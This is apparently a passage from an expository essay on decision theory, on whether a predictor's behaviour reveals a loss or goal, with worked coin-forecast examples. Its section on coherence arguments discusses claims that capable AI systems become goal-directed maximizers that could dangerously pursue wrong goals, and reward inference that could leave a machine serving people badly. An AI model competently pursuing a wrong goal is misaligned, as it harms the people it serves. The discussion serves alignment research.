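Changing the criterion can leave a problem with no admissible predictor. In *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, Ryabko (2019) studies predictors that forecast each symbol of an endless sequence from the symbols before it. The analyst specifies a set of probability laws, any of which might generate the sequence. A predictor's loss is its long-run extra log loss per symbol compared with a forecaster that knows the true law. Ryabko proves that if the lowest achievable worst-case loss over the set is above zero, no predictor is admissible.

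If the best worst-case loss is positive, the proof constructs an improvement on any predictor ρ. There is some law μ under which ρ has a positive loss. Let ρ′ assign to every sequence the average of the probabilities that ρ and μ assign to it. Then ρ′ gives each sequence at least half the probability that ρ gives it, so its total log loss is at most one bit higher. One bit adds nothing to the average loss over an endless sequence. By the same reasoning, ρ′ has zero loss when μ is the true law. So ρ′ is at least as good as ρ under every law and better under μ.

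Suppose, for example, that the possible laws are all fixed sequences of heads and tails. A predictor that always forecasts 0.5 loses one bit per flip on each of them. No predictor has a lower worst-case loss, because for any predictor there is a sequence in which every flip has an outcome to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 0.5. But averaging the constant forecast with the law "always heads" reduces the loss on that sequence to zero and leaves it at one bit on all the others. We can then add a second sequence in the same way, then a third, and so on, and every predictor we reach can still be improved.

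If the possible laws are instead coins with a fixed bias, Laplace's rule brings the long-run loss to zero for every coin, so it is admissible. But a rule that forecasts 0.5 for the first million flips and then switches to Laplace's rule is also admissible, because a finite stretch of bad forecasts doesn't affect the long-run average.

A version of the complete class theorem holds in Ryabko's setting. For every predictor, there is a Bayes rule that does at least as well under every law, with a prior that gives weight to only countably many laws. For finite sequences, Ryabko also shows that the total log loss of such a rule after n symbols exceeds the original predictor's by at most about 8 log n. These results show that every predictor has a Bayesian competitor that does about as well or better, but not that the predictor is itself Bayes-optimal.

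Polson and Zantedeschi compare criteria that apply to different parts of a forecasting system. One part might forecast a probability, while another reports a set of outcomes that should contain the true one at least 90% of the time. A set containing every possible outcome always meets that requirement, so they compare the sets that meet it by expected size, where smaller is better. One of their examples combines a set that is admissible in this sense, within a specified family, with the forecast h/n, which is inadmissible under log loss. They prove that none of the four criteria they study implies any other.

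They also show that internal consistency isn't enough for admissibility. After seven heads in ten flips, the rule h/n forecasts heads with probability 0.7. If that probability is correct, the next forecast will be 8/11 with probability 0.7 and 7/11 with probability 0.3, which averages exactly 0.7. The expected change in the forecast is always zero under the rule's own probabilities, yet the rule is inadmissible under log loss.

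We can therefore call a predictor admissible only if we specify which output we are judging, under which loss, over which states and over what period. Saying that it infers well doesn't specify any of these.

### The claim that any behaviour fits some prior

Some statements of the complete class theorem omit the condition of admissibility. One comes from active inference, a research programme associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Active inference describes perception and action as a single process of Bayesian inference, and treats a system's preferences as prior beliefs about what it will observe. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) states the theorem as the claim that "for any pair of behaviours and preferences" some prior makes the behaviour Bayes-optimal.

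Taken literally, this is false. Suppose the preferences are squared error and the behaviour is to forecast one minus the probability given by Laplace's rule, which is 1 − (h+1)/(n+2) after h heads in n flips. For ten flips this is (11−h)/12, so the forecast after seven heads is 0.333, and each additional head lowers it.

The risk of the reversed rule is [121(1−2θ)² + 10θ(1−θ)]/144, and the risk of the constant forecast of 0.5 is 36(1−2θ)²/144. The first is larger for every θ from 0 to 1, so the constant forecast dominates the reversed rule.

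| Rule | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (h+1)/12 | 0.0174 | 0.0157 | 0.0107 | 0.0069 |
| always 0.5 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.2500 |
| 1 − (h+1)/12 | 0.0174 | 0.1490 | 0.5440 | 0.8403 |

An inadmissible rule can still be Bayes-optimal, because a prior that gives some possibilities zero probability can make a dominated rule optimal. To refute the claim, we have to show that the reversed rule isn't optimal under any prior.

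Under squared error, the Bayes-optimal forecast is the posterior mean, the average of θ given the record. For two possible biases θ₁ < θ₂, both strictly between 0 and 1, changing one tail in the record to a head multiplies the odds of θ₂ against θ₁ by θ₂(1−θ₁)/[θ₁(1−θ₂)], which is greater than 1. Each extra head therefore moves weight from lower biases to higher ones, so the posterior mean rises or stays the same. The reversed forecasts fall with every head, so they cannot be posterior means.

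The only remaining priors are those confined to coins that never or always land heads. These allow any forecast after a mixed record, as they did for h/10. But such a prior requires a forecast of 0 after ten tails if it gives weight to θ = 0, and a forecast of 1 after ten heads if it gives weight to θ = 1. The reversed rule forecasts 11/12 and 1/12 in these cases, so it isn't a Bayes rule for these priors either. Nor is it a limit of Bayes rules, because its forecasts fall as heads increase, and a limit of forecasts that never fall cannot fall.

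On a charitable reading, Friston and colleagues meant admissible behaviours. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, from the same literature, states the theorem for admissible decision rules paired with cost functions, and applies it to a class of neural networks whose dynamics minimize a given cost function. As in the correct version of the theorem, the cost function is an input, and the theorem supplies a model of the world and a prior to go with it.

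*What is value* states a looser version, in which every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one pair of prior and cost function, and possibly for several. This is true, at least where the theorem holds without limits, because the loss under which the rule is admissible can serve as the cost function. But if we may choose the cost function after seeing the rule, admissibility no longer excludes anything. For example, the reversed rule is Bayes-optimal for the uniform prior if the loss is (1−θ−a)², which rewards forecasting the probability of tails. Finding a prior and a loss that make a predictor Bayes-optimal is therefore no evidence that it infers well if we can choose the loss to fit the predictor.

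Even with the missing condition restored, the theorem describes only behaviour. Friston and colleagues accept this limit. They often write that systems "look as if" they are making inferences, and they say that whether the Bayesian description fits a system's internal dynamics "is a question that cannot be answered". They reason that an outside observer has no access to the internal states, which they define as hidden behind a boundary. This reasoning doesn't apply to a trained network, because anyone with the weights can compute every internal state.

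### From low training loss to Bayes-optimality

For trained networks there is a shorter route to Bayes-optimality that doesn't require admissibility. In the coin simulation, the training loss (y−a)² for a coin with bias θ averages θ(1−θ) plus the risk R(θ, δ) of the network's rule. Averaging over all the simulated coins gives

average training loss = 1/6 + r(π, δ),

where 1/6 is the average of θ(1−θ) and r(π, δ) is the Bayes risk, with the programmer's distribution of coins as the prior π. The first term doesn't depend on the network. A network with the lowest possible average training loss therefore has the lowest possible Bayes risk, which makes it Bayes-optimal by definition.

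The programmer wrote the prior into the simulation, so we don't need a separating hyperplane to find it. The lowest possible average loss is 1/6 + 1/72, or about 0.1806, and a network reaches it only if it gives Laplace's forecast after every record. Such a network is Bayes-optimal, and it is therefore admissible, because the uniform prior gives weight to every region of possible biases and the risks are continuous. The original argument ran the other way, from admissibility to Bayes-optimality.

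This approach also works for imperfect networks. A network's average loss exceeds the minimum by the average squared difference between its forecasts and Laplace's. If the loss is 0.001 above the minimum, the forecasts differ from Laplace's by about 0.032 in root mean square. The order-sensitive network fails the admissibility test, but a spread of 0.01 between its forecasts adds little to its average loss.

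The average has to cover the whole distribution that the examples come from. A low loss on a finite training set is weaker evidence, because a network could memorize the eleventh flip of every coin in a small training set and reach a loss of zero, which is below the minimum for new coins. How closely actual networks match Bayesian predictions is an empirical question.

The same reasoning works when nobody has drawn a state such as θ. A language model trained with log loss on the next word minimizes its average loss by giving each word its probability in the training distribution, given the preceding text. The average loss and the best predictor are the same whether an analyst treats the topic or the author as the hidden state, or uses a single state for all the text.

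This route can replace the admissibility steps in the argument about implicit objectives. A predictor that has learned its task as well as possible is Bayes-optimal for the training distribution and the training loss, but both come from the trainer. If the programmer had simulated equal numbers of coins with biases 0.3 and 0.7, the recovered prior would have been an even mix of the two. The loss would still have been (y−a)², which the programmer also chose. The networks that store, compute or search for Laplace's forecasts all reach the same minimum of 0.1806, so reaching it doesn't show that a network represents the loss or uses it to choose an output.

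## Deciding which losses say something about the model

The complete class theorem requires us to choose the loss in advance. If we choose it after seeing how a model behaves, we can always find a loss that the behaviour minimizes, so we learn nothing about the model by finding one. The argument about implicit objectives therefore works only if we restrict which losses count.

### Losses that fit any behaviour

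A constant loss gives every output the same score in every state. Every decision rule then has the same risk in every state, so no rule dominates another and all of them are Bayes-optimal for every prior. Laplace's rule and a rule that picks its forecasts at random both minimize this loss.

We can also tailor a loss to a single rule δ. Count the observation x as part of the state, so that a state is a pair (θ, x), and define

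L((θ, x), a) = 0 if a = δ(x), and 1 otherwise.

The rule δ has zero loss in every state. A rule that gives a different forecast after seven heads has a loss of 1 in every state where the record shows seven heads. So δ is Bayes-optimal for every prior, and it is the only Bayes-optimal rule if the prior gives every record a positive probability.

An ordinary-looking loss can fit strange behaviour, just as an artificial-looking tailored loss can. For example, the reversed rule fits the loss (1−θ−a)², the squared distance between the estimate a and one minus the true bias θ. Under this loss, the reversed rule has exactly the risk that Laplace's rule has under squared error.

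One might hope to exclude tailored losses by leaving the observation out of the state again, so that the loss depends only on the coin's bias and the forecast. This excludes very little. Take any rule that gives eleven different forecasts, however scrambled, such as 0.9 after two heads and 0.1 after eight. Write a_h for its forecast after h heads, and q_h for the posterior density of θ after h heads, starting from the uniform prior. Then define

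L(θ, a_h) = ∫q_h² − 2q_h(θ),

and give every other forecast a loss of 0. After i heads, the forecast a_j has an expected loss of ∫(q_i − q_j)² − ∫q_i². This is smallest when j = i, where it is negative, so the scrambled rule gives the best possible forecast after every record.

Leaving the observation out of the loss does matter for the network whose forecast depends on the order of the flips. Two orders with seven heads give the same posterior, so a given forecast has the same expected loss after either order. Such a loss can make 0.66 and 0.67 tie, but it can't make 0.66 strictly better after one order and 0.67 strictly better after the other.

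Like the brick in Hubinger and colleagues' example, a rock minimizes a loss that is 0 if it stays put and 1 otherwise. Laplace's rule and the scrambled rule also each minimize some loss.

### Allowing only losses that reward accuracy

Suppose we count only squared error. Some behaviour then fails the test, because no prior makes the reversed rule optimal. If a rule passes, its forecasts are the posterior means under some prior, which is a real finding about its behaviour. But by counting only squared error, we have assumed that the predictor aims at accuracy, which the argument was supposed to establish.

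The assumption can also lead to the wrong answer. Suppose a predictor starts from a uniform prior and hedges by aiming to report a number a halfway between the coin's bias θ and 0.5. It minimizes ((θ + 0.5)/2 − a)², and its forecast after h heads in ten flips is (h+7)/24, or 0.583 after seven heads. A predictor that minimizes ordinary squared error gives the same forecasts for ten flips if its prior has density proportional to θ⁶(1−θ)⁶, which favours nearly fair coins. An analyst who allows only accuracy losses would mistake the first predictor's hedging for a belief that coins are usually nearly fair. On longer records the two predictors' forecasts differ. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the hedging predictor reports 0.598 and the other reports 0.675.

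Evidence from outside the forecasts can justify restricting the family of losses we consider. If programmers trained the network on (y−a)², squared error is a sensible first hypothesis, though it comes from the training code and not from the forecasts. An analyst who knows the model's beliefs can then sometimes work out which loss in the restricted family fits its outputs.

### Preferring the simplest description

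A preference for simple explanations may not pick out the sensible loss, even though squared error takes one short formula to write down and a tailored loss seems to need a list of every output. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that favoring simplicity is not enough for an observer who tries to infer what people want from what they do.

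Their set-up divides behaviour into two parts, a planner and a reward function. A policy π is a function from situations to actions. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns reward functions into policies, and it contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains the policy if p(R) = π.

The reversed coin forecasts show why the observer has to infer the reward and the planner together. Suppose two networks forecast 0.333 after seven heads in ten flips. Network A reads the flips correctly and minimizes (1−θ−a)². Network B minimizes ordinary squared error, but its input swaps heads and tails, so it counts three heads and forecasts 4/12. The networks have different rewards and planners but the same policy. Network B would forecast 0.667 if an engineer repaired its input.

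Mindermann and Armstrong first prove a "no free lunch" result, which states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. More observation would not help, because they assume the observer already knows the complete policy and the environment.

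They distinguish unknown rationality from two milder problems in inferring rewards. Doubling every reward changes neither the best policy nor the person's preferences, so that ambiguity is harmless. Several rewards may also explain optimal behaviour in one environment, but an observer can often separate them by watching the agent behave optimally in others. Unknown rationality is worse because the observer can make any reward fit the agent's behaviour by changing the assumed planner.

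A machine that acts on its guess about someone's reward could serve that person very badly. A policy's regret under a reward function is how far its value falls short of the best achievable value. Mindermann and Armstrong use a theorem of Everitt and colleagues to show that every policy has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the machine cannot rule that one out.

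Results of this type usually lose their force once one favours simple hypotheses. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They then describe three degenerate pairs that explain any policy π:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
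- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

The zero reward corresponds to the constant loss, and the reward of 1 for whatever π does corresponds to the tailored loss. Suppose (p, R) is the simplest pair that explains π. A program can run p on R to obtain π and then build a degenerate pair from π with a few more instructions, so each degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation. The tailored reward doesn't require a long list, because the program can compute the policy instead of storing it. For Laplace's rule, the tailored loss requires only the formula (h+1)/12, while the Bayesian explanation requires a prior, a likelihood, squared error and an instruction to minimize.

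Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and flipping the signs adds only a few instructions to the program.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify human biases in detail. In experiments on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so choosing one account adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that this part of their argument is qualitative.

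The proof depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the intended pair is written as the single character "0" and every other pair is very long. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore limit the result to languages that, like ordinary ones, can briefly express the steps from one pair to another.

Assuming that a predictor infers well rules out the planner that always returns π, because that planner would make the same forecasts whatever the loss. It does not rule out the greedy planner with the tailored reward, which obtains the highest possible reward at every step. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner that observations of behaviour cannot supply. They suggest that people share such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's motives. But the observer in their theorem sees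 only the policy. Anyone who has a network's weights can also study how it computes its outputs, which provides evidence about the planner that the theorem leaves out.

### Being representable as having a goal

Philosophers have debated the same problem through representation theorems. A typical theorem, such as Leonard Savage's from 1954, starts with an agent's preferences among gambles. If those preferences meet certain conditions, such as transitivity, then some probability function and utility function can be found under which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The probability function is unique, and so is the utility function apart from its zero point and scale.

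Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that even such a theorem doesn't show that the agent has those probabilities and utilities. They compare this to a bank machine, which can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain action will endanger her, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, although they no longer describe his mind.

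A defender could answer that such a mind is impossible because beliefs and desires always fix preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this is an extra assumption, and ask whether it is empirical or a matter of definition. As an empirical claim, it conflicts with how people behave. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found reliable violations of expected utility theory in experiments, and psychologists have since developed theories that predict choices better.

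The claim can still hold if utility includes every impulse, habit and bias. The driver might love bargains on groceries, for example. But then utility is, as Meacham and Weisberg put it, "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". An agent maximizes such a utility by definition, so we can no longer use the theory to criticize a choice as a mistake. The same is true of a predictor if "its loss" means whatever loss its forecasts minimize. Network B, with heads and tails swapped in its input, would then be making no error.

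Interpretivists hold that we attribute beliefs and goals to make sense of behaviour, and that nothing further inside the agent has to match the attribution. The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett said we can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it should do given its beliefs and desires. A chess player facing a computer uses the third strategy, since calculating the state of every circuit would take far too long. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett held that having beliefs is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and well.

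Dennett also answered examples like the rock. One could describe a lectern as believing that it is at the centre of the civilized world and wanting to stay there, but this adds no predictive power because anyone could already predict that the lectern would stay put. A tailored loss has the same defect, because nobody can use it to predict an output without first working out what the rule will do.

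This appeal to compact descriptions can't use Mindermann and Armstrong's measure of simplicity. A program that contains a planner and a reward can compute the policy, so the shortest such program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Describing a policy in terms of goals therefore never makes an exact description much shorter. It can still save effort for an observer with limited time and partial information who will accept some errors. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett allowed that two imperfect descriptions could serve an observer about equally well, with no further fact making one of them correct.

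For coin forecasts, "minimizes squared error from a uniform prior" is a compact description that also covers records the observer has never seen. For example, it predicts a forecast of 16/22, or 0.727, after fifteen heads in twenty flips. The network that always divides by twelve doesn't match this prediction, so an interpretivist could deny that it has this goal on longer records. On ten-flip records, however, the lookup table, the formula and the searching network all fit the description. If having a goal only means being compactly predictable in this way, all three share the goal on these records, and having a goal in this sense doesn't imply an internal search. Researchers have based formal measures of goal-directedness on the idea that goals help to predict behaviour, but a system can score well on them without searching.

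### When two descriptions are the same

If having beliefs and utilities is a fact about an agent's psychology, we have to decide which differences between descriptions of the agent matter. Lyle Zynda raised this problem in 2000 by showing that numbers that aren't probabilities can represent the same preferences that probabilities do. He concluded that being representable as having probabilities is not the same as having them. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott builds on Zynda's example and asks which representations describe the same psychology in different notation.

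Suppose a gamble is worth 4 units of utility if a coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, and an agent gives heads a probability p of 0.7. The table shows four ways to value the gamble.

| Number for belief | Heads | Tails | How to value the gamble | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.7 | 0.3 | multiply each number by the utility, then add | 3.1 |
| 10p | 7 | 3 | multiply each number by the utility, then add | 31 |
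| 9p + 1 | 7.3 | 3.7 | multiply by the utility and subtract the utility, then add | 27.9 |
| 10ᵖ | 5.01 | 2.00 | raise each number to the power of the utility, then multiply | 1,259 |

The values differ, but all four methods rank every set of gambles in the same order. Elliott compares them to ways of measuring length. If a ruler assigned ten to the power of the length in metres, joining two rods end to end would multiply their numbers instead of adding them, but the rods would be no different. Elliott argues that the four rows likewise describe one psychology, provided that the rule for valuing gambles changes with the numbers.

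Elliott's test requires each independent ingredient of one theory, such as beliefs or utilities, to correspond to an ingredient of the other through a fixed, reversible conversion of its numbers. Corresponding ingredients must also lead to the same preferences.

Some descriptions that give identical preferences fail this test. One kind changes the beliefs and adds an attitude to risk that exactly cancels the change. Another lets the value of an outcome depend on the state of the world. For the coins with biases 0.3 and 0.7, for example, one description has an even prior and ordinary squared error. A second has a prior of 25% on the 0.3 coin and 75% on the 0.7 coin, with a loss that doubles squared error for the 0.3 coin and multiplies it by two thirds for the 0.7 coin. Both give a forecast of 0.687 after seven heads in ten tosses, and they agree after every other record too. But the first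 describes a predictor that gives the coins equal probability and their errors equal weight, while the second describes one that gives the 0.7 coin a higher probability and its errors less weight. No fixed conversion turns one loss into the other, because the same squared error produces a different loss for each coin in the second description.

A constructivist, who treats probabilities and utilities as summaries of preferences, would see no real difference between these two descriptions. Elliott disagrees, and thinks beliefs and utilities exist independently of preferences and help to cause them. If Elliott is right, the test shows which descriptions differ, but we need other evidence to decide which one is true of a given agent.

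Elliott's test also suggests a reply to part of Mindermann and Armstrong's argument. Minimizing −R is the same as maximizing R, and the two descriptions differ only in sign, as a statistician's losses differ from an economist's utilities. On this view, the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) describe the same psychology in two notations. The danger that Mindermann and Armstrong identify would arise when a machine separates −R from −p and tries to maximize −R on the person's behalf.

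### Coherence and goal-directed behaviour

An argument much like the one about predictors has circulated in AI safety for years. It starts from coherence arguments, according to which an agent whose choices don't maximize expected utility must be following a dominated strategy. A highly capable AI system would correct at least the flaws that people could notice, so it would look to them like an expected utility maximizer. Such maximizers pursue goals, and an AI system that competently pursues the wrong goal would be dangerous.

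In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah objected to inferring that an agent has goals because it maximizes expected utility. He gave an action a utility of 1 if the agent's policy would take it after a given history, and 0 otherwise. Every policy maximizes the utility function built from it in this way, including the policies of a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither seems to pursue a goal, and nobody can exploit them, because it is hard to identify anything they want.

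The construction depends on what counts as an outcome. In Shah's post, outcomes are whole histories, just as the tailored loss included the observation in the state. Suppose an agent trades an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for an apple, paying a penny each time. It ends up with the same fruit and three pennies fewer. It has wasted money if its utility depends only on what it owns at the end, but if its utility depends on the history, it may have wanted exactly that sequence of trades. Restricting utilities to snapshots of the world would rule out the second explanation, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility has that form. Utilities restricted in this way also leave out some things that people value.

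Shah makes an exception for agents that maximize an explicitly represented utility function. Such a function has to be fairly simple to fit inside the agent, and Shah expects simple utility functions to usually lead to goal-directed behaviour. Shah also accepts that people may well choose to build goal-directed systems, but that is a claim about people's choices and doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

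Grace (2021) answers in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not on whether an outsider can invent some that fit its behaviour. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving yet, but the second couple has a reason to resolve its conflict and will probably drive off.

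An assistant program might buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrade for $2 more to add morning classes, and then accept a $1 discount to use the gym only in the evenings. Some utility function fits this sequence. But if the program wants its user to have both money and a good membership, and weighs the two inconsistently, it has an incentive to change. Grace expects such changes to make an agent less conflicted while leaving its aims roughly the same. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing an exact sequence of trades. It would then waste less effort and pursue its aims more forcefully.

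Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans have long remained incoherent. The argument may also not apply to a system with nothing like preferences. Commenting on Grace's post on LessWrong, Richard Ngo replied that the main gap is in the account of goal-directedness. If any behaviour counts as maximizing expected utility, then maximizing expected utility is not an adequate theory of what it means to be goal-directed, however likely AI systems are to do it.

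The post *there are no coherence theorems* (2023) makes a more basic objection, that the theorems people cite do not show what the argument's first step requires. Representation theorems, for example, assume that preferences satisfy certain conditions, and don't show that an agent who violates those conditions will follow a dominated strategy. The complete class theorem does connect dominated rules with Bayes-optimality, but only after someone has fixed the loss.

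Grace's reply does little to help show that a predictor has an objective, because it starts from an agent that already has preferences. But Grace also mentions pressure from the process that creates a system, and training puts this kind of pressure on a predictor. For example, further training tends to make the order-sensitive network's forecasts depend less on the order of the flips. This pressure works the same way whether the network computes a formula or searches through candidate forecasts.

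## Recovering the loss when the model's beliefs are known

An odd forecast can come from an odd prior, an odd loss or a mistake, but we can narrow down the cause if we know the forecaster's probabilities. Suppose a predictor always gives the forecast with the lowest expected loss, its forecasts don't influence the outcomes, and we know that it gives heads a probability of 8/12 after seven heads in ten flips. If it reports 0.583, its loss cannot be squared error. Knowing its probability therefore keeps us from mistaking the hedging predictor for one with a prior that most coins are nearly fair. We learn less from a report of 0.667, because many different losses lead to it.

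Economists study this problem to learn, for example, whether a forecaster would rather predict too much than too little. Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters’ Preferences*, assume that the observer sees an endless sequence of forecasts and knows the probabilities behind each one. Even then, the observer can't distinguish a loss from the same loss multiplied by a positive constant, or with an added amount that depends only on the outcome, because neither change affects which forecast is best. Such losses count as the same loss here.

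### Probability forecasts

Suppose the predictor believes that the next flip will land heads with probability q, and reports the probability p. With heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, its expected squared error is q(1−p)² + (1−q)p², whose derivative with respect to p is 2(p−q). Its expected log loss is −q log p − (1−q) log(1−p), whose derivative is (p−q)/[p(1−p)]. Both derivatives are negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so both expected losses are smallest at p = q.

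A loss for probability forecasts is a proper scoring rule if reporting the forecaster's actual probability minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report does. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Squared error for probabilities is now called the Brier score. John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956. Two forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, use the Brier score and log loss respectively, but a forecaster who only wanted the best expected score would enter the same probability in both.

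There are infinitely many such rules. For a yes/no outcome, we can pick any positive function w and find a loss whose expected value changes at the rate w(p)(p−q). Squared error has w(p) = 2, and log loss has w(p) = 1/[p(1−p)]. Choosing w(p) = p gives a less familiar loss, p³/3 for tails and p³/3 − p²/2 + 1/6 for heads. Its expected value is also lowest at p = q. The choice of w affects how quickly the expected loss grows as the report moves away from q, but not where the minimum lies.

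Some natural losses are not proper. The absolute error |y−p| has expected value q + p(1−2q), which falls as p rises whenever q is above one half, so a predictor that minimized it would report 1 after seven heads. If a predictor consistently reports its own probabilities, we can therefore rule out absolute error, but we can't tell which strictly proper rule it uses.

The same holds for forecasts of more than two outcomes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines these rules for whole probability distributions and recommends them for fitting models as well as judging forecasts. For forecasts that depend on observations, Waghmare and Ziegel state that the average loss under a strictly proper rule is lowest exactly when the predictor gives the true distribution of outcomes for each observation, except perhaps on a set of observations with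 probability zero. Two networks that reached this minimum after training on different strictly proper rules would therefore give the same forecasts.

### Forecasts of a mean

A forecaster who must give a single number for an uncertain quantity has to choose which feature of the distribution to report. Suppose our predictor starts with a uniform prior, sees seven heads in ten flips, and forecasts the number of heads in the next two. The probability of two heads is 8/12 × 9/13, or 0.462. The probability of one head is 0.410, and that of none is 0.128. The mean is 1.333, the median is 1 and the most likely number is 2. The predictor minimizes its expected loss by reporting the mean under squared error, the median under absolute error, and the most likely number under a loss of 1 for every wrong number.

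A predictor that reports one feature of a distribution, such as the mean, can score poorly under a loss that rewards another, such as the median. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knew the process forecast the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Across 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Absolute error rewards forecasts of the median, which was well below the mean because the prices were mostly small with occasional large values.

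If a predictor always reports the mean, squared error is only one of the losses that could explain it. Take any strictly convex function φ, which is one whose graph curves upwards, and define

L(y, a) = φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y−a),

where y is the outcome and a the forecast. This is a **Bregman loss**. It measures how far the graph of φ at y lies above the line that touches the graph at a. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error, since y² − a² − 2a(y−a) = (y−a)².

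To find the best forecast, we differentiate with respect to a. For a single outcome y, the derivative is

−φ′(a) − φ″(a)(y−a) + φ′(a) = φ″(a)(a−y).

Averaging over the forecaster's beliefs replaces y with its mean m, so the derivative of the expected loss is φ″(a)(a−m). If φ″ is positive, the expected loss falls until a reaches m and rises afterwards, so the best forecast is the mean for every such φ.

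Leonard Savage proved the converse in 1971, and Gneiting states it with its technical conditions. If the mean is the best forecast under every distribution on a bounded range, the loss must be a Bregman loss. A predictor that always reports means therefore has some Bregman loss, but its reports carry no information about φ. Gneiting also notes that the probability of heads is the mean of an outcome that equals 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so proper scoring rules for probability forecasts of yes/no outcomes are Bregman losses too, with weight w = φ″.

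These losses can represent very different attitudes to error. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, uses a family with φ(x) = 2eᵏˣ/k², where k is any nonzero number. Suppose k = 1 and the outcome is 0. A forecast that is too high by 1 has a loss of 2, while one that is too low by 1 has a loss of 0.53. Under squared error, both would have a loss of 1. The mean is still the best forecast under a Bregman loss, although economists have generally thought that such an asymmetry must push the best forecast away from it. Apart from changes of scale, squared error is the only symmetric Bregman loss.

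The same freedom exists for many other features of a distribution. If a smooth loss has a single best forecast where its expected slope is zero, multiplying the slope by a positive function of the forecast leaves the zero in place. Gneiting calls this Osband's principle, after an unpublished 1985 thesis. *Elicitation and Identification of Properties* (Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues, 2014) proves a general version. For a given feature, and under technical conditions, it describes all the losses whose expected value rises as the forecast moves further from the right answer. The formula always contains a weight function that can be chosen freely.

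### Forecasts of a quantile

The α-quantile of a continuous distribution is the value with probability α below it, so the median is the 1/2-quantile. Each strictly increasing function g gives a loss of (1−α)[g(a) − g(y)] when the forecast a is above the outcome y and α[g(y) − g(a)] when it is below. With g(x) = x and α = 1/2, this loss is half the absolute error.

Raising the forecast slightly increases the loss if the outcome is below it and reduces the loss if the outcome is above it. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate g′(a)[P(y<a) − α], which is zero when the probability below the forecast is α. The function g affects only the size of this rate, so the α-quantile minimizes the expected loss for every loss in this family.

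Lieli and Stinchcombe illustrate the ambiguity with two tables of losses for three possible outcomes. Here the outcomes are 0, 1 and 2 heads in the next two flips, and the expected losses use probabilities of 0.128, 0.410 and 0.462 respectively.

| Forecast | Loss A: 0 heads | 1 head | 2 heads | Expected loss A | Loss B: 0 heads | 1 head | 2 heads | Expected loss B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
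| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.79 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.05 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1.21 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.92 |

The best forecast under both losses is the median, which here is one head. The median would be best whatever the probabilities, because both losses are distances between forecast and outcome on a line. Loss A places the three outcomes at 0, 1 and 3, and loss B places them at 0, 3 and 4. Changing the forecast from one head to two reduces the loss by the gap between them if two heads come up, and increases it by the same amount otherwise. So the change helps only if the probability of two heads is above one half, however wide the gap is. The same reasoning applies to the choice between none and one.

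Yet A and B are different preferences. A forecaster who has committed to "one head" would find two heads twice as bad as no heads under loss A, but no heads three times as bad as two under loss B. Forecasters with these two losses would want most to avoid different errors, even though their forecasts would be the same. Any weighted sum of A and B with positive weights also gives the same forecasts.

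### Limiting the choice of forecasts

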